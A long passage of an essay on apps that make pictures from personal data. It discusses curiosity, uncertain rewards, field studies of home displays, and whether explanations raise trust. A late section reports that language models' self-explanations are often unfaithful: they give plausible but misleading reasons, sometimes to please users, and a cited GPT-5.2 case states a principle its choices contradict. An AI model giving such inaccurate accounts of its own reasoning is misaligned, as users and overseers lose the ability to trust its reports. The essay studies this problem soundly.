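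She can put a number on this for any feature that she can score, such as brightness from 0 to 100. She takes many pairs of pictures, squares the difference in brightness within each pair, and averages the results separately for same-entry pairs ($D_{\text{same}}$) and different-entry pairs ($D_{\text{diff}}$). The data's share of the variation in brightness is then roughly

$$1-\frac{D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{diff}}}$$

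If the averages are 300 and 400, the data account for about a quarter. If the app displays its prompts, as the KAIST one did, she can divide the rest too, by running the same prompt many times in a generator that doesn't reword it. With invented numbers:

| Pairs of pictures | Average squared difference | What the increase measures | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | 120 | The seed | 30% |
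| Same entry, new prompt | 300 | GPT-4's wording and choice of style | 45% |
| Different entries | 400 | The data | 25% |

The shares may be quite different for another feature. Her data might have a large effect on what the picture shows and almost none on its style. To get an overall figure, she could ask a stranger to rate how different the pictures in each pair look, without telling them which pairs share an entry.

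The table leaves out anything that stays the same in every picture. If an app gives everyone a serene landscape, serenity is left out because it doesn't vary. She can find these constant qualities by looking at pictures the app made from other people's data. A quality that appears in all of them isn't evidence about her, even if it is the one that moved her.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how much of a picture comes from the data when that data is a diary or health log. The KAIST archive would be a good place to start, because the app saved every version of a picture, and five participants made several from the same data.

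### A good prompt for reflection can carry little data

Park and colleagues would probably object that all this measures the wrong thing. They argue that pictures should leave people room to interpret, and shouldn't be treated as the "right answer" about a situation or emotion. Willison came to a similar view after readers pushed back. He wrote that most people find it difficult to think about themselves, and that even a couple of sentences attached to a star sign can help.

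They have a good case. One of P7's pictures led her to ask why she had walked so much, and she remembered the rush that had worn her out. Her memory is no less reliable if her heart rate contributed nothing to the picture. After seeing her pictures, P6 wondered if she had become too obsessed with controlling her screen time. She can judge this from her own experience, whether or not her data produced the birdcages in them.

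How much of the picture comes from the data matters when a user's conclusion depends on the system having perceived something about her. P3 grew more certain about her future partly because she believed the app understood her. If the islands came from GPT-4's tendencies, that reason for confidence was unfounded, though she may have had others. A user can ask herself whether she would still believe her conclusion if she learned that the picture came from someone else's diary.

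Researchers could test this by giving half the participants pictures made from their own entries and the other half pictures made from a stranger's, then revealing the swap at the end, as Forer did. If both groups reflected equally deeply, the benefit would come from stopping each evening to think about a picture, and an app could offer this without collecting any personal data.

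## Does unpredictability keep people curious?

If people benefit mainly from stopping each evening to think about a picture, they benefit only as long as they keep up the habit. Many KAIST participants looked forward to each new picture, and Park and colleagues say curiosity and imagination drove the participants' tracking. It is less clear whether unpredictable pictures can hold someone's interest for months, because most of the evidence comes from trivia questions, small rewards and devices that researchers put in people's homes before today's image generators existed.

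### Wanting to know

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who wrote from the 1950s to the 1970s, traced curiosity to features of what a person is looking at, such as its novelty, complexity and power to surprise. In his account, people like a moderate amount of these, because they find a very familiar picture dull and a very strange one unpleasant. Novelty fades with repeated viewing, so a style of picture that is interesting in the first week may be dull by the tenth.

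In *The Psychology of Curiosity* (1994), the economist George Loewenstein described curiosity as the feeling of a gap between what someone knows and what she wants to know. The feeling is a little like hunger, and learning the answer satisfies it. People must already know something about a subject to notice the gap, which is why those who have never played chess seldom wonder how a game ended. Loewenstein illustrated the idea with a grid of blank squares on a computer screen. People clicked on more squares when the grid hid one large picture of an animal than when each square hid a different animal. With the single picture, every part they uncovered drew attention to the parts still missing.

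In 2009 Min Jeong Kang, Loewenstein and colleagues used trivia questions to test how curiosity varies with confidence. People guessed each answer, rated their confidence and curiosity, and then saw the answer. They were least curious when they had no idea or felt sure, and most curious in between. A simple measure of uncertainty, $p(1-p)$, follows the same pattern, where $p$ is the probability someone gives her guess of being right. It is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.09 when $p$ is 0.9, and zero when she is certain the guess is right or wrong.

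On the first night, the woman who logs her steps, mood and diary has no idea what picture the app will make from them. After a week she may suspect that another calm landscape is coming and be keen to see if she is right. After three months she may be nearly sure. The app picks a new random seed each time, so every picture will still be new, but the seed only guarantees different details, which may not be enough to keep her curious.

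P8, who logged her music, seems to have reached this stage by the tenth day, when she switched to K-pop to get away from her usual nature scenes. Her pictures still varied by chance, but she had to change the data to feel surprised again.

### Rewards that vary

Shen, Fishbach and Hsee (2015), in *The Motivating-Uncertainty Effect*, report that people put more effort, time and money into getting a reward of uncertain size than a certain one worth more on average. In one experiment, they asked people to drink 1.4 litres of water in two minutes. Some would get $2 for finishing, and others would get $1 or $2, depending on a coin toss. The coin-toss offer was worth only $1.50 on average, but more people finished the water for it, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Uncertainty Can Improve Motivation* (2015). Coglode's *Motivating-Uncertainty Effect*, a summary for marketers, gives the completion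 rates as 70% for the uncertain reward and 43% for the certain one.

The effect appeared only when people focused on pursuing the reward and not on the reward itself. In another experiment that Coglode summarises, people who had to name their highest bid in advance offered about $2.40 for a bag of four truffles and $1.40 for a bag of either two or four. People who went straight into the rounds of bidding offered more for the uncertain bag.

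Like the water drinkers, someone who records her day to see a picture in the evening does the work first and learns the result at the end. Pressing "regenerate" is closer to the repetition experiments in *The Fun and Function of Uncertainty* (Shen, Hsee and Talloen, 2018), where participants found out after each try what they had earned and decided whether to go again. The uncertain reward was always worth less on average than the certain one.

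| Task | Certain reward | Uncertain reward | Average repetitions, certain | Average repetitions, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running laps in Hong Kong | 5 points | 3 or 5 points | 7.45 | 13.93 |
| Practising sums in Chicago | 2 stars | 1 or 2 stars | 4.85 | 8.62 |
| Buying plasters in Chicago | 10 cents back | 5 or 10 cents back | 9.42 | 13.64 |
| Answering paid surveys online | HK$40 | HK$20 or HK$40 | 20.31 | 25.96 |

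Each of the two Chicago experiments had a third group that helps to explain the effect. In the practice task, participants drew a card after each round to learn how many stars they had won, and could later exchange the stars for sweets. The third group had to leave their cards face down until the practice period ended, and did only 3.74 rounds on average, so uncertainty encouraged people only when they found out the result at once. In the shopping task, the third group got the same mixture of five-cent and ten-cent coupons but could see each one before deciding whether to buy. They bought 8.65 plasters on average, so variety alone did not help either. Shen and colleagues conclude that finding out is pleasant in itself, and that people repeat the action partly for that pleasure.

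The other two results need more caution. Among the 82 runners, the uncertain group varied about three times as much as the certain one, so a few very keen people may account for much of the gap. In the survey experiment, only 67% of the people offered uncertain pay answered any surveys, compared with 88% of those offered certain pay. People who disliked the gamble could stay away, so those who took part in the uncertain group may have been more willing workers. Counting everybody, the two groups completed almost the same number of surveys (4,265 and 4,180), although the researchers paid the uncertain group about a quarter less for each one.

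If image generators work in the same way, unpredictability may discourage some people from trying one but bring back those who do. A user who presses "regenerate" learns the result within seconds, the condition that mattered in Chicago. But the runners knew they would get either three points or five, and that five was better. Someone waiting for a picture doesn't know the possible results and has no score by which to judge the one she gets.

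### Drawing cards

Users themselves compare image generation to games of chance. Chinese-speaking users often call regenerating a picture "drawing cards" (*chouka*), a term from mobile games that sell random characters. English speakers talk about "re-rolling", and some compare the button to a slot machine. The Hong Kong runners in the uncertain group drew an actual card after each lap. Shen and colleagues also mention Gachapon, toys sold in closed capsules from vending machines, which gave the mobile games their other name, "gacha".

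The comparison is partly right about how the rewards arrive. Suppose a woman makes picture after picture from the same diary entry and keeps track of her favourite. If her taste doesn't change, each of her $n$ pictures is equally likely to be the best, so the newest one has a chance of $1/n$ of beating all the others. The number of favourites she can expect to have had, counting the first picture, is

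$$1+\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}$$

This comes to about 2.9 after ten pictures and 5.2 after a hundred, so ninety more attempts would bring her only about two more improvements. As with a slot machine, she can't predict when they will come, but her odds get steadily worse while the machine's stay the same. If she only wants a good picture of her day, she has reason to stop after a handful. Changing the prompt gives her new odds, which may be part of why some artists would rather experiment than follow a tutorial.

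The more serious charge is that random rewards make people use a product compulsively. It draws on animal research, in which pigeons that got food unpredictably for pressing a lever kept pressing for longer after the food stopped than pigeons that got food every time. Shen and colleagues point out that their own finding differs because it concerns what people do while the rewards are still coming.

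Compulsive use also differs from frequent use, because a compulsive user continues despite wanting to stop or being harmed by it. Shen and colleagues measured how often people repeated a task, and some of their experiments limited repetition. The practice session in Chicago lasted 20 minutes, and a new survey became available only every 12 hours. The results support a weaker claim, that unpredictability can lead people to repeat something more often than they would for the payoff alone.

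Little in the KAIST study looks like gambling. Participants who regenerated pictures from the same data were looking for the one that fitted best, which gave them a reason to stop. But a three-week university study of people who like to reflect is unlikely to find compulsive use, and the pictures were free. Apps that sell pictures by the credit are more like slot machines, because users pay for each attempt whether or not they like the result.

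### Pictures with no right answer

Some designers have a different explanation, which is that an unclear result holds people's attention because they have to work out its meaning for themselves. In *Ambiguity as a Resource for Design* (2003), William Gaver, Jacob Beaver and Steve Benford argued that designers should sometimes make things ambiguous on purpose for this reason. The ambiguity can be in the information, in the setting where people come across the thing, or in how they feel it relates to them. One of their suggestions was to over-interpret data so that people wonder how much of the interpretation to believe. An app that turns a step count and a heart rate into a picture of a misty bamboo forest does this.

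Phoebe Sengers and Gaver extended this argument in *Staying open to interpretation* (2006). They proposed that several competing interpretations of a system can "fruitfully co-exist", so a designer needn't decide which one is correct. The same year, Romero, Pousman and Mateas described Tableau Machine as an "alien presence" in the home. People treat such a system as an agent with its own intentions and also as a strange mirror of their lives. To keep people thinking, what it shows has to be less than obvious but still recognizably related to their lives. The KAIST researchers later adopted this balance.

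Loewenstein's theory and the designers' approach make different predictions about how long interest lasts. In Loewenstein's theory, curiosity ends when people get the answer, so a system must keep creating new gaps in their knowledge. In the designers' approach, viewers can return to a picture that has no single correct reading and find something else in it.

One picture can involve both kinds of interest. The woman with the diary app wonders what the picture will look like, and she finds out seconds after pressing the button. If it contains a bridge, she may wonder why, and she might learn the reason from the prompt if the app displays it. But there is no correct answer to how the bridge relates to her day, so she can think about it tonight and change her mind next week. P11, who logged his reading, went back to saved pictures days later to recall the mood behind them.

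Pressing "regenerate" satisfies only the wish to see what comes next. It may even interfere with a slower kind of interest, because a new picture replaces the one the user was thinking about. For P4, though, regenerating encouraged that slower interest, since she had to think about her day to choose between the versions.

### Months in real homes

Researchers need to leave a system with people for months to find out whether open interpretation keeps them interested. Gaver's group in London did this twice, with systems that turned home sensor readings into ambiguous messages. The systems used fixed rules instead of an image generator, but the basic idea was close to the KAIST app's.

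*Enhancing Ubiquitous Computing with User Interpretation* describes the earlier version, which printed a daily horoscope for a large household of parents, nearly grown children, partners and lodgers. Over several months they read it regularly and often talked about it. For example, they might accept that the house had been busy but reject the advice to slow down.

*Anatomy of a Failure* (Gaver, Bowers and colleagues, 2009) describes the second version, which a married couple, D and S, had in their flat for three months in 2008. Each morning it printed a card with a saying such as "work is a natural form of relaxation". The researchers had hoped for a "sweet spot" between randomness and accuracy, where a message would be close enough to the truth to be meaningful and far enough from it to make people think. They didn't find it. D and S soon lost interest and showed no regret when the researchers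 removed the system.

The couple saw an accurate card as redundant, since they already knew what they had done, and an inaccurate one as a mistake, so neither impressed them for long. D did once feel that a card captured her mood, when she was ill on the sofa and it read "we are closer to ants than butterflies". But the previous day's card had warned against an easy life, so she suspected that the system just thought she was being lazy. Many KAIST participants, by contrast, took a match as a sign of understanding and a mismatch as insight.

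Gaver and colleagues offer several explanations. The system kept no memory of earlier days, so its messages could be favourable about staying at home one morning and critical the next, and the couple stopped trying to make sense of them. In a large household, even an accurate message can tell people something new, because they don't always know what the others have been doing, whereas two people in a small flat already know. A diarist knows even more about her own day, which suggests that a picture that simply reported it would bore her quickly.

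The KAIST app had no memory either, yet P3 and P6 found continuing stories in their pictures. A picture of an island may be easier to fit into a story than a sentence that gives advice, but pictures didn't fix the London system. When the researchers replaced its sayings with photographs, D got one of somebody ironing and said she didn't like ironing, so she wasn't sure what it was telling her.

The London researchers also suspected that their system did too much with its data, because it reduced hundreds or thousands of sensor readings to one label for the day and then chose a sentence to fit that label. Their more successful devices used something simple, such as the weight of objects on a table, to navigate something rich, such as aerial photographs. The KAIST app looks more like those devices, since it turned two numbers into a landscape. But aerial photographs show a real place, while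 GPT-4 made up most of the bamboo forest. Gaver and colleagues thought that their own system's sentences could be a "misleading elaboration" of the label, and that description also fits the forest.

The two London households also differed in how much they knew about the system's purpose. The researchers told the first almost nothing. Its members speculated that they were being spied on, and took a sensor apart. Gaver and colleagues believe that curiosity about the research kept them interested as much as the horoscopes did. The researchers told D and S the purpose in advance and built sensors that displayed what they had detected. The couple used these displays mainly to find out why a card was wrong. Too many things changed between the two versions to know what made the difference, but opacity may have kept the first household curious. Loewenstein's theory would predict this, because the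 first household still had a question to answer.

*Living with Tableau Machine* (Pousman, Romero and colleagues, 2008) reports the closest test involving pictures, in which three Atlanta families had the system in their homes for six to eight weeks. Four ceiling cameras measured movement, and software turned it into abstract pictures of gears, blocks and smokestacks. Busy rooms led to angular designs, and calm, crowded rooms to delicate curves. The picture normally changed every few minutes, but a person who moved around in front of the screen could get a new one every five seconds, much as a user of an image generator now presses "regenerate".

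At first the families tried to work out how their behaviour affected the pictures. The machine remained puzzling, but they kept interacting with it. Because of a mistake in the set-up, one family's machine produced pictures that depended only on the time of day and chance, though it otherwise worked normally. The researchers discovered the mistake on the last day. The interviewer, who did not know about it, had found this family less engaged than the others.

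Pousman and colleagues stress that this was not a controlled experiment, and a family can be less interested in a machine for many reasons. Still, the result differs from that of the random mood meter in the previous section, which several people found perceptive in a single short session. Random output may impress people for an evening, but over six weeks they have time to notice that nothing they do makes a difference.

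### What three weeks of diaries can show

The KAIST diaries can rule out a quick failure like the one in London, where D and S made up their minds early and did not change them. Several KAIST participants were still finding new meanings in the third week, including P3, who wrote about her island on day 17. They also showed other signs that Gaver and colleagues associate with success, such as sharing the pictures with friends and working them into their routines.

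A slower decline is much harder to detect in three weeks. If interest halved every two months, it would fall by only about 22% in 21 days, which is easy to miss among 16 people whose enthusiasm varies from day to day. After six months, it would have fallen by about 88%.

The researchers seem to have expected some decline. They chose three weeks partly to avoid habituation, and kept Park's own trial short because a longer one might have become stale.

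By the third week, participants' answers had begun to repeat. Park and colleagues take this as a sign that they had captured a comprehensive range of experiences and ideas, but it could also mean that participants were running out of new things to see in the pictures. When D and S stopped finding new ways to talk about their system, Gaver and colleagues counted this as a symptom of failure.

The dates of the pictures could help decide between these explanations. The task required only 384 of the 1,380 pictures, one a day and one extra each week from each person, so about 1,000 were optional. Curiosity was already fading if most of the optional pictures came in the first week, but lasting if they were spread evenly. The app filed the pictures by date, so the researchers could count how many came each week.

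An even spread would still not prove that the pictures alone kept people interested, because participants also received nightly reminders and payment. The weekly request for new ways to use the pictures, which produced 82 ideas, may also have kept the experience fresher than an ordinary app would. D and S kept looking at their cards for three months mostly because they had agreed to take part in a study. A stronger test would leave the app on people's phones after the reminders and payments stop, and count who still opens it six months later.

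## Do explanations make people trust the system more?

The London household kept reading its printed horoscopes while knowing almost nothing about the system that produced them. Not knowing how a system works may keep people curious, but many people expect it to reduce users' trust, and expect an explanation to restore that trust. Nobody seems to have tested whether an explanation changes people's trust in pictures made from personal data, so for now the evidence has to come from other kinds of systems. The most careful tests used a mood detector and a system for grading essays.

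### A mood meter with coloured words

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, replaced the random E-meter with one that responded to what people wrote. They used 6,249 journal entries from 164 people who had rated their own moods to pick the 600 words that best predicted the ratings, and gave each word a positive or negative weight. The new meter added up the weights as a person typed. It was off by about 16 points on average on a scale from 0 to 100, so it was somewhat informative but often wrong.

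The researchers asked 41 online workers to write at least 100 words about an emotional experience. Twenty-three saw only the gauge. The other 18 also saw each word the meter recognised change colour as they typed, green for positive and orange or red for negative. Afterwards everyone rated the meter's accuracy, the mood of their own writing and the mood the meter had assigned to it. The gap between the two mood ratings measured how far the meter had contradicted them.

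With the gauge alone, people judged accuracy almost entirely by whether the meter agreed with them (the correlation between gap and perceived accuracy was −0.90). With coloured words, the correlation was −0.18, too weak to distinguish from zero. Springer and Whittaker summarised the pattern in an equation:

$$A = 6.99 - 1.74\,V - 1.41\,W + 1.06\,VW$$

Here $A$ is perceived accuracy, $V$ is the gap, and $W$ is 1 for people who saw coloured words and 0 for the rest. The equation gives these values:

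| Gap between the user's rating and the meter's | Gauge only | Gauge and coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The two columns are equal at a gap of about 1.3. People who thought the meter had got them right rated it lower if they could see how it worked, while people who thought it had got them badly wrong rated it higher. The figures are rough because there were 41 participants.

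The colours gave satisfied users something to object to. One had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the meter treated "thrilled" as very positive. In an earlier round with 12 students, one had assumed that the meter compared the number of positive and negative words, but the colours didn't support this. "I had a solid theory before, but it's falling apart," the student said. Another student had called the meter inaccurate and untrustworthy. After seeing the colours, the same student worked out that the meter had mistakenly rated a sentence about a best friend's arrest as partly happy because of the words "best friend".

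Springer and Whittaker explain this by analogy with conversation. People expect an explanation when something has gone wrong, so an explanation nobody needed can suggest that something has. A simpler reading is that the colours gave everyone more evidence about a mediocre meter, which moved strong opinions in both directions towards the middle. People who had seen the meter match their own judgement once were rating it as nearly perfect, so a lower rating was more accurate.

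The equation concerns perceived accuracy, which is only part of trust. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) had 74 people use both versions and then asked them directly about trust. Beforehand, people expected the coloured version to be slightly more accurate for them (4.57 against 4.24). Afterwards, their preferences split evenly, 37 to 37, and their trust in the two versions did not differ.

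Nearly a quarter of those who chose the plain gauge did so because they believed it considered their writing as a whole, while the coloured version looked only at single words. In fact, both used the same word weights. Hiding how the meter worked improved these people's opinion of it because they could imagine a better one. Similarly, a user who never sees the prompt behind her picture can imagine that the app considered her whole week.

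### Three explanations of one grade

Kizilcec ran a related test in 2016 on 103 people taking an online course (*How Much Information?*). The learners marked one another's essays, and software adjusted the marks to allow for harsh, lenient or careless graders. The learners also marked their own essays, which showed what grades they expected.

Kizilcec assigned learners at random to one of three explanations. The shortest gave only the grade. The next added that the software had corrected for bias and accuracy in classmates' grading, and named the statistical method. The longest also showed the classmates' original marks and how the software had changed them. Learners then answered four questions, and Kizilcec averaged their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6.

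| Explanation | Trust when the grade was lower than expected | Trust when it was about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| The grade and the method | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The grade, the method and the original marks | 2.77 | 3.89 |

On average, the explanation made no detectable difference to trust. But among learners with a disappointing grade, trust was highest with the moderately detailed explanation and lowest with the most detailed one. Kizilcec suggests that the raw marks in the most detailed explanation may have confused people, or drawn their attention away from the fair procedure and back to the unwelcome result. Learners did report understanding the grading less well with that explanation than with the moderately detailed one.

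The intermediate explanation mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few learners could have checked. Learners also read that the software corrected for harsh graders, so the text may have worked more as a promise of fairness than as an explanation. Kizilcec acknowledges that this promise may have been necessary. The six groups averaged only 17 people, and one of the four questions was about trust in classmates, not the software.

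In both the essay and mood studies, the people an explanation can win over are those who feel the system has got them wrong. It is less clear how much to explain. More detail helped the disappointed users of the E-meter but not the disappointed essay writers, perhaps because coloured words show how the meter works, while a list of marks mostly shows that some classmates disliked the essay.

It is hard to say whether a picture has disappointed someone. The essay writer had a grade in mind and the E-meter user knew how she felt, but someone who gets a bamboo forest from her step count wasn't expecting any particular scene. Many KAIST participants took a poor fit as an insight. Reading the prompt might give them the first thing specific enough to judge as wrong.

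### Newer experiments

In several recent experiments, explanations raised trust, though not necessarily by helping people predict the system. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), people designed a chatbot's personality, some with a display of the traits inside the model and some without. Those with the display trusted their chatbot more (5.60 against 5.13), but were no more confident that they could predict its behavior. Trust changed by a similar amount in both groups during the chat, so the difference may have arisen before anyone saw how the chatbot behaved.

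*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested AI-written explanations of the charts that researchers use to show how a model works. The explanations raised the trust ratings of 128 participants by about 0.26, and nearly all of this increase (0.24) came from people feeling that they understood better. But people can feel they understand something when they don't, a problem that also arose with the microscope heat map.

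The closest experiment on image generators is *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026). Its system asks users questions and lists their inferred preferences in a panel they can edit. Users reported better understanding and control, and one felt reassured that the AI "has understood what I am asking for". The explanation was useful because users could correct a mistake without starting again. The researchers warn that users must notice a bias in the panel to remove it, and may miss one they share. The panel also suits people who have a definite picture in mind, unlike someone who asks an image generator what her diary looks like.

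### What current products disclose

The explanation an image product offers is either a record that the software keeps as it works or an account that a model writes afterwards in reply to a question.

| Disclosure | What the user learns | What she doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | The words sent to the generator | Why the language model chose them |
| Gemini's Sources button | The photo Gemini selected | How the photo affected the picture |
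| ChatGPT's Sources list | Some of the chats, memories, files and emails behind a response | Which other factors mattered |
| Asking the chatbot | A reason in plain words | Whether it was the real reason |

When a separate generator draws the picture, the rewritten prompt is the best of the four records, because that generator receives nothing else about the user. Both OpenAI and Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* explain where developers can find it.

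*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which some participants used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4 reworded their prompts. No participant knew this might happen. The researchers had to send GPT-4 a hidden instruction to leave the comparison group's prompts alone. Participants in the reworded group who tried to learn which phrases worked were partly learning about GPT-4's phrases.

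Even when people can see the prompt, they have to guess which words produced which part of the picture. *GenTune* (2025) presents a tool that helps professional designers make that connection. Its makers compared it with a system that already showed the full prompt, so they evidently thought that reading the prompt wasn't enough.

Gemini's Sources button works well for the narrower question of which sources Gemini used for an image, because a user can see at once if Gemini has mistaken her sister for her mother. Some responses have no button, according to Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps*. Google says she can also ask Gemini which sources it used for an image. More generally, it says Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it took from connected apps, and that users can ask if it doesn't. The answer they get is Gemini's own explanation rather than a record of what it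 used.

ChatGPT gained a similar feature in May 2026. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) described it as showing "some of the context" behind a personalised answer. Users can open a listed chat or file, delete a saved memory, or mark a source as irrelevant. But according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the list "may not show every factor that shaped a response", so a user can learn something from a chat that appears on it but can't conclude that ChatGPT ignored one that doesn't. VentureBeat calls the list "model-reported context" and contrasts it with the logs that companies keep of what their software retrieves. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain how the software compiles the list.

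### The sign in the dog picture

In spring 2025, shortly after OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats, Simon Willison uploaded a photo of his dog Cleo sitting on gravel and asked ChatGPT to dress her in a pelican costume. The costume was good, but ChatGPT also added a background with the sea, a flying pelican and a large blue sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he is based, which he hadn't mentioned in his request (Willison, 2025, *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*).

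Willison asked ChatGPT why the sign was in the picture. It replied that the sign matched the gravel, plants and mural in his photo, that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before, and that the sign was meant to add a "playful, location-specific flair". It also offered to restore the original courtyard. Willison told it to remove the sign, and the new picture had neither the sign nor the flying pelican.

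Asking helped him find a likely source for the sign and get the picture he had wanted, and he learned that the new memory feature could affect his images. But he could check only part of the reply. When he later had ChatGPT print its profile of him, it placed him in Half Moon Bay, with several mentions between June and October 2024, and noted his fondness for pelicans. An image generator would be unlikely to add that town's name by chance, so his old chats very probably caused the sign.

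ChatGPT wrote the remarks about the mural and the playful flair after the picture existed, using the conversation, the profile and a question that assumed there was a reason. There was no record of why the sign was included. A chatbot with "based in Half Moon Bay" in front of it would probably offer the town as a reason whether or not it was the cause, so the reply is weak evidence that it was. The sign and the profile together are much stronger evidence.

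He would have learned more by making the picture again. Suppose he had made five pictures with memory on and five with it off, and the sign had appeared in four of the first five and none of the others. If memory made no difference, the sign would favour the memory-on pictures this strongly only about once in 42 tries. He could then have tried a different photo. If the sign also appeared behind a dog on a living-room carpet, the gravel and mural had little to do with it.

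Willison also got the profile by asking ChatGPT, but this time he asked it to copy out text it had received, "complete and verbatim", and copying requires no knowledge of causes. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, uses the same method. Its tool for importing memories is a prompt that asks the other chatbot to list everything it has stored, as Willison (2026) points out in *Quoting claude.com/import-memory*. Copying can go wrong too. ChatGPT also couldn't give him instructions for opting out of its own memory feature.

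Claude's first memory feature showed users more of what it was doing than ChatGPT's did. It searched old chats in steps visible on the screen, so a user could see when it looked something up, which Willison welcomed in September 2025. Similar steps in ChatGPT would have shown him whether it had fetched an old chat about Half Moon Bay before it drew the dog, but not how much the chat influenced the picture.

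### How well models explain themselves

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt that language models' explanations of themselves are faithful: the models lack access to the processes that generate their output, asking for an explanation can change the decision, and models can produce coherent but misleading reasons, for instance to please the user.

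Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and collected each model's answer and its explanation. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removed:

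$$\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the predictors' accuracy. If they were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, it removed 9 of every 30 errors and scored 0.3. Across the 18 models, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The explanations therefore contained real information, but most of the errors remained.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, so anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

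Models also explained their own answers better than other models did, including stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign of self-knowledge, which seems to contradict the claim that models lack access to their own workings. Both may be true, because a model's explanation might reflect its general tendencies without any knowledge of how it reached a particular answer. Similarly, a person can know that she buys too many books without remembering why she bought a particular one.

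*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) sets two conditions for introspection. A model's description of itself has to match its behaviour, and both must have a common cause, so that the match isn't a coincidence. When the researchers trained models on a decision task, faithful descriptions emerged much later than the behaviour itself. Targeted training can make these descriptions more faithful, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), so today's weaknesses may not be permanent.

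These results concern text. A chatbot that sends a prompt to a separate image generator is in a worse position to explain the picture, because it wrote only the prompt. It might give a fair account of why its prompt included mist in a bamboo forest. If a user asks why the mist is thicker on the left, it will probably give a reason, even though it had no part in that detail.

### Disclosing the data and leaving the meaning open

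Park and colleagues advise designers to offer hints instead of clear explanations, so they would not want most of these explanations in a diary app. If a user read in the app that the bridge in a picture stood for her new job, she might stop wondering about the bridge.

Grill and Andalibi (2022), in *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, interviewed social media users about software that infers emotions from their posts. Many were uncomfortable with the idea of accurate inferences, and some felt such inferences threatened their freedom to develop, so they wanted platforms to preserve ambiguity and privacy. But participants also found current transparency inadequate, and wanted to know enough about the technology to contest its claims and to think about what they posted.

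An explanation can tell people what data an app used and still let them interpret the picture themselves. For example, a diary app might draw a bamboo forest for a woman who logs her steps, mood and diary. Without saying what the forest means, the app could list Tuesday's diary entry and step count as used, her heart rate and photos as not used, and the ink wash style as chosen by the AI from a fixed list.

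| What the app discloses | What she can now rule out | How open the picture stays |
|---|---|---|
| The data it used | That the forest reflects her heart rate | As open as before |
| Its standing rules | That the brushwork was invented for her | Nearly as open |
| The full prompt | That the app "saw" something not in the text | Less open, if the prompt states a meaning |
| An AI's interpretation | Little, since the interpretation may be invented | Much less open |

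For the list to work, the software has to record what data it passes on. If the app instead asked the language model afterwards which data it had used, she would get an account with the same weaknesses as ChatGPT's reply about the sign.

She has practical reasons to want the list. Some KAIST participants were willing to post their pictures because the pictures were discreet. A sign naming her home town would spoil that, and she might not notice it before posting. Google calls unwanted connections between unrelated topics "over-personalization" and asks users to report them, which is easier if they can see what the system connected. ChatGPT's own list isn't shared with the picture either, because OpenAI leaves Sources out of shared conversations.

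The full prompt is harder to classify because it both records what happened and suggests a meaning. Once P5 has read that the long shadows in her picture symbolise "the upcoming challenges", she may find it hard to see anything else in them. Springer and Whittaker recommend starting with simple feedback and offering detail in stages when users ask for it. Half of their student participants saw the coloured words only after they had finished writing and pressed a button marked "How was this rating calculated?" A picture app could similarly wait until the user has written down her own interpretation before offering the prompt, so that she can compare the two.

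A tougher objection is that the list could take away a belief that helps people. Springer and Whittaker cite research in which false reports that people's stress was low had beneficial effects, so an inaccurate belief about a system can help a person. Someone who feels that an app sensed her exhaustion may be disappointed to read that it used only a step count. But the list would leave memories such as P7's intact. People would mainly lose the kind of confidence P3 had, which rested partly on her belief that the app understood her. A designer who hides the sources to protect that confidence is making the decision for her.

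## When results vary, do people rely on them less?

A user who never sees an image generator's prompt or list of sources can still learn something about it by pressing "regenerate". If the same diary entry produces a grey street and then a sunny harbour, she can see that the entry alone did not determine the picture's mood. Whether she then relies on the app less depends on what she was relying on it for.

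### Three things a user may rely on

Someone who types diary entries into an image generator may rely on the picture as a finished product, such as wallpaper for her phone. She may also rely on it as a statement about herself, as a few KAIST participants did when a picture changed their mood or their plans. Or she may rely on the system to look after her data, which she does each time she types in another entry.

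| What she relies on | What she does | What varying pictures from one entry tell her |
|---|---|---|
| The picture as a product | Uses it, posts it, prints it | That she has more to choose from |
| The picture as a statement about herself | Changes her view of her day, her mood or her plans | That chance supplied part of the statement |
| The system as a keeper of her data | Keeps typing, uploading or connecting accounts | Almost nothing |

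People can judge an image generator's output by looking at it. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), 48 people rated pictures made from altered prompts. When the researchers replaced "raven" with the invented word "greagoft", the picture barely changed, and satisfaction averaged 4.9. Satisfaction averaged only 2.6 when they replaced "leaves and flowers" with it, and the picture plainly missed the request.

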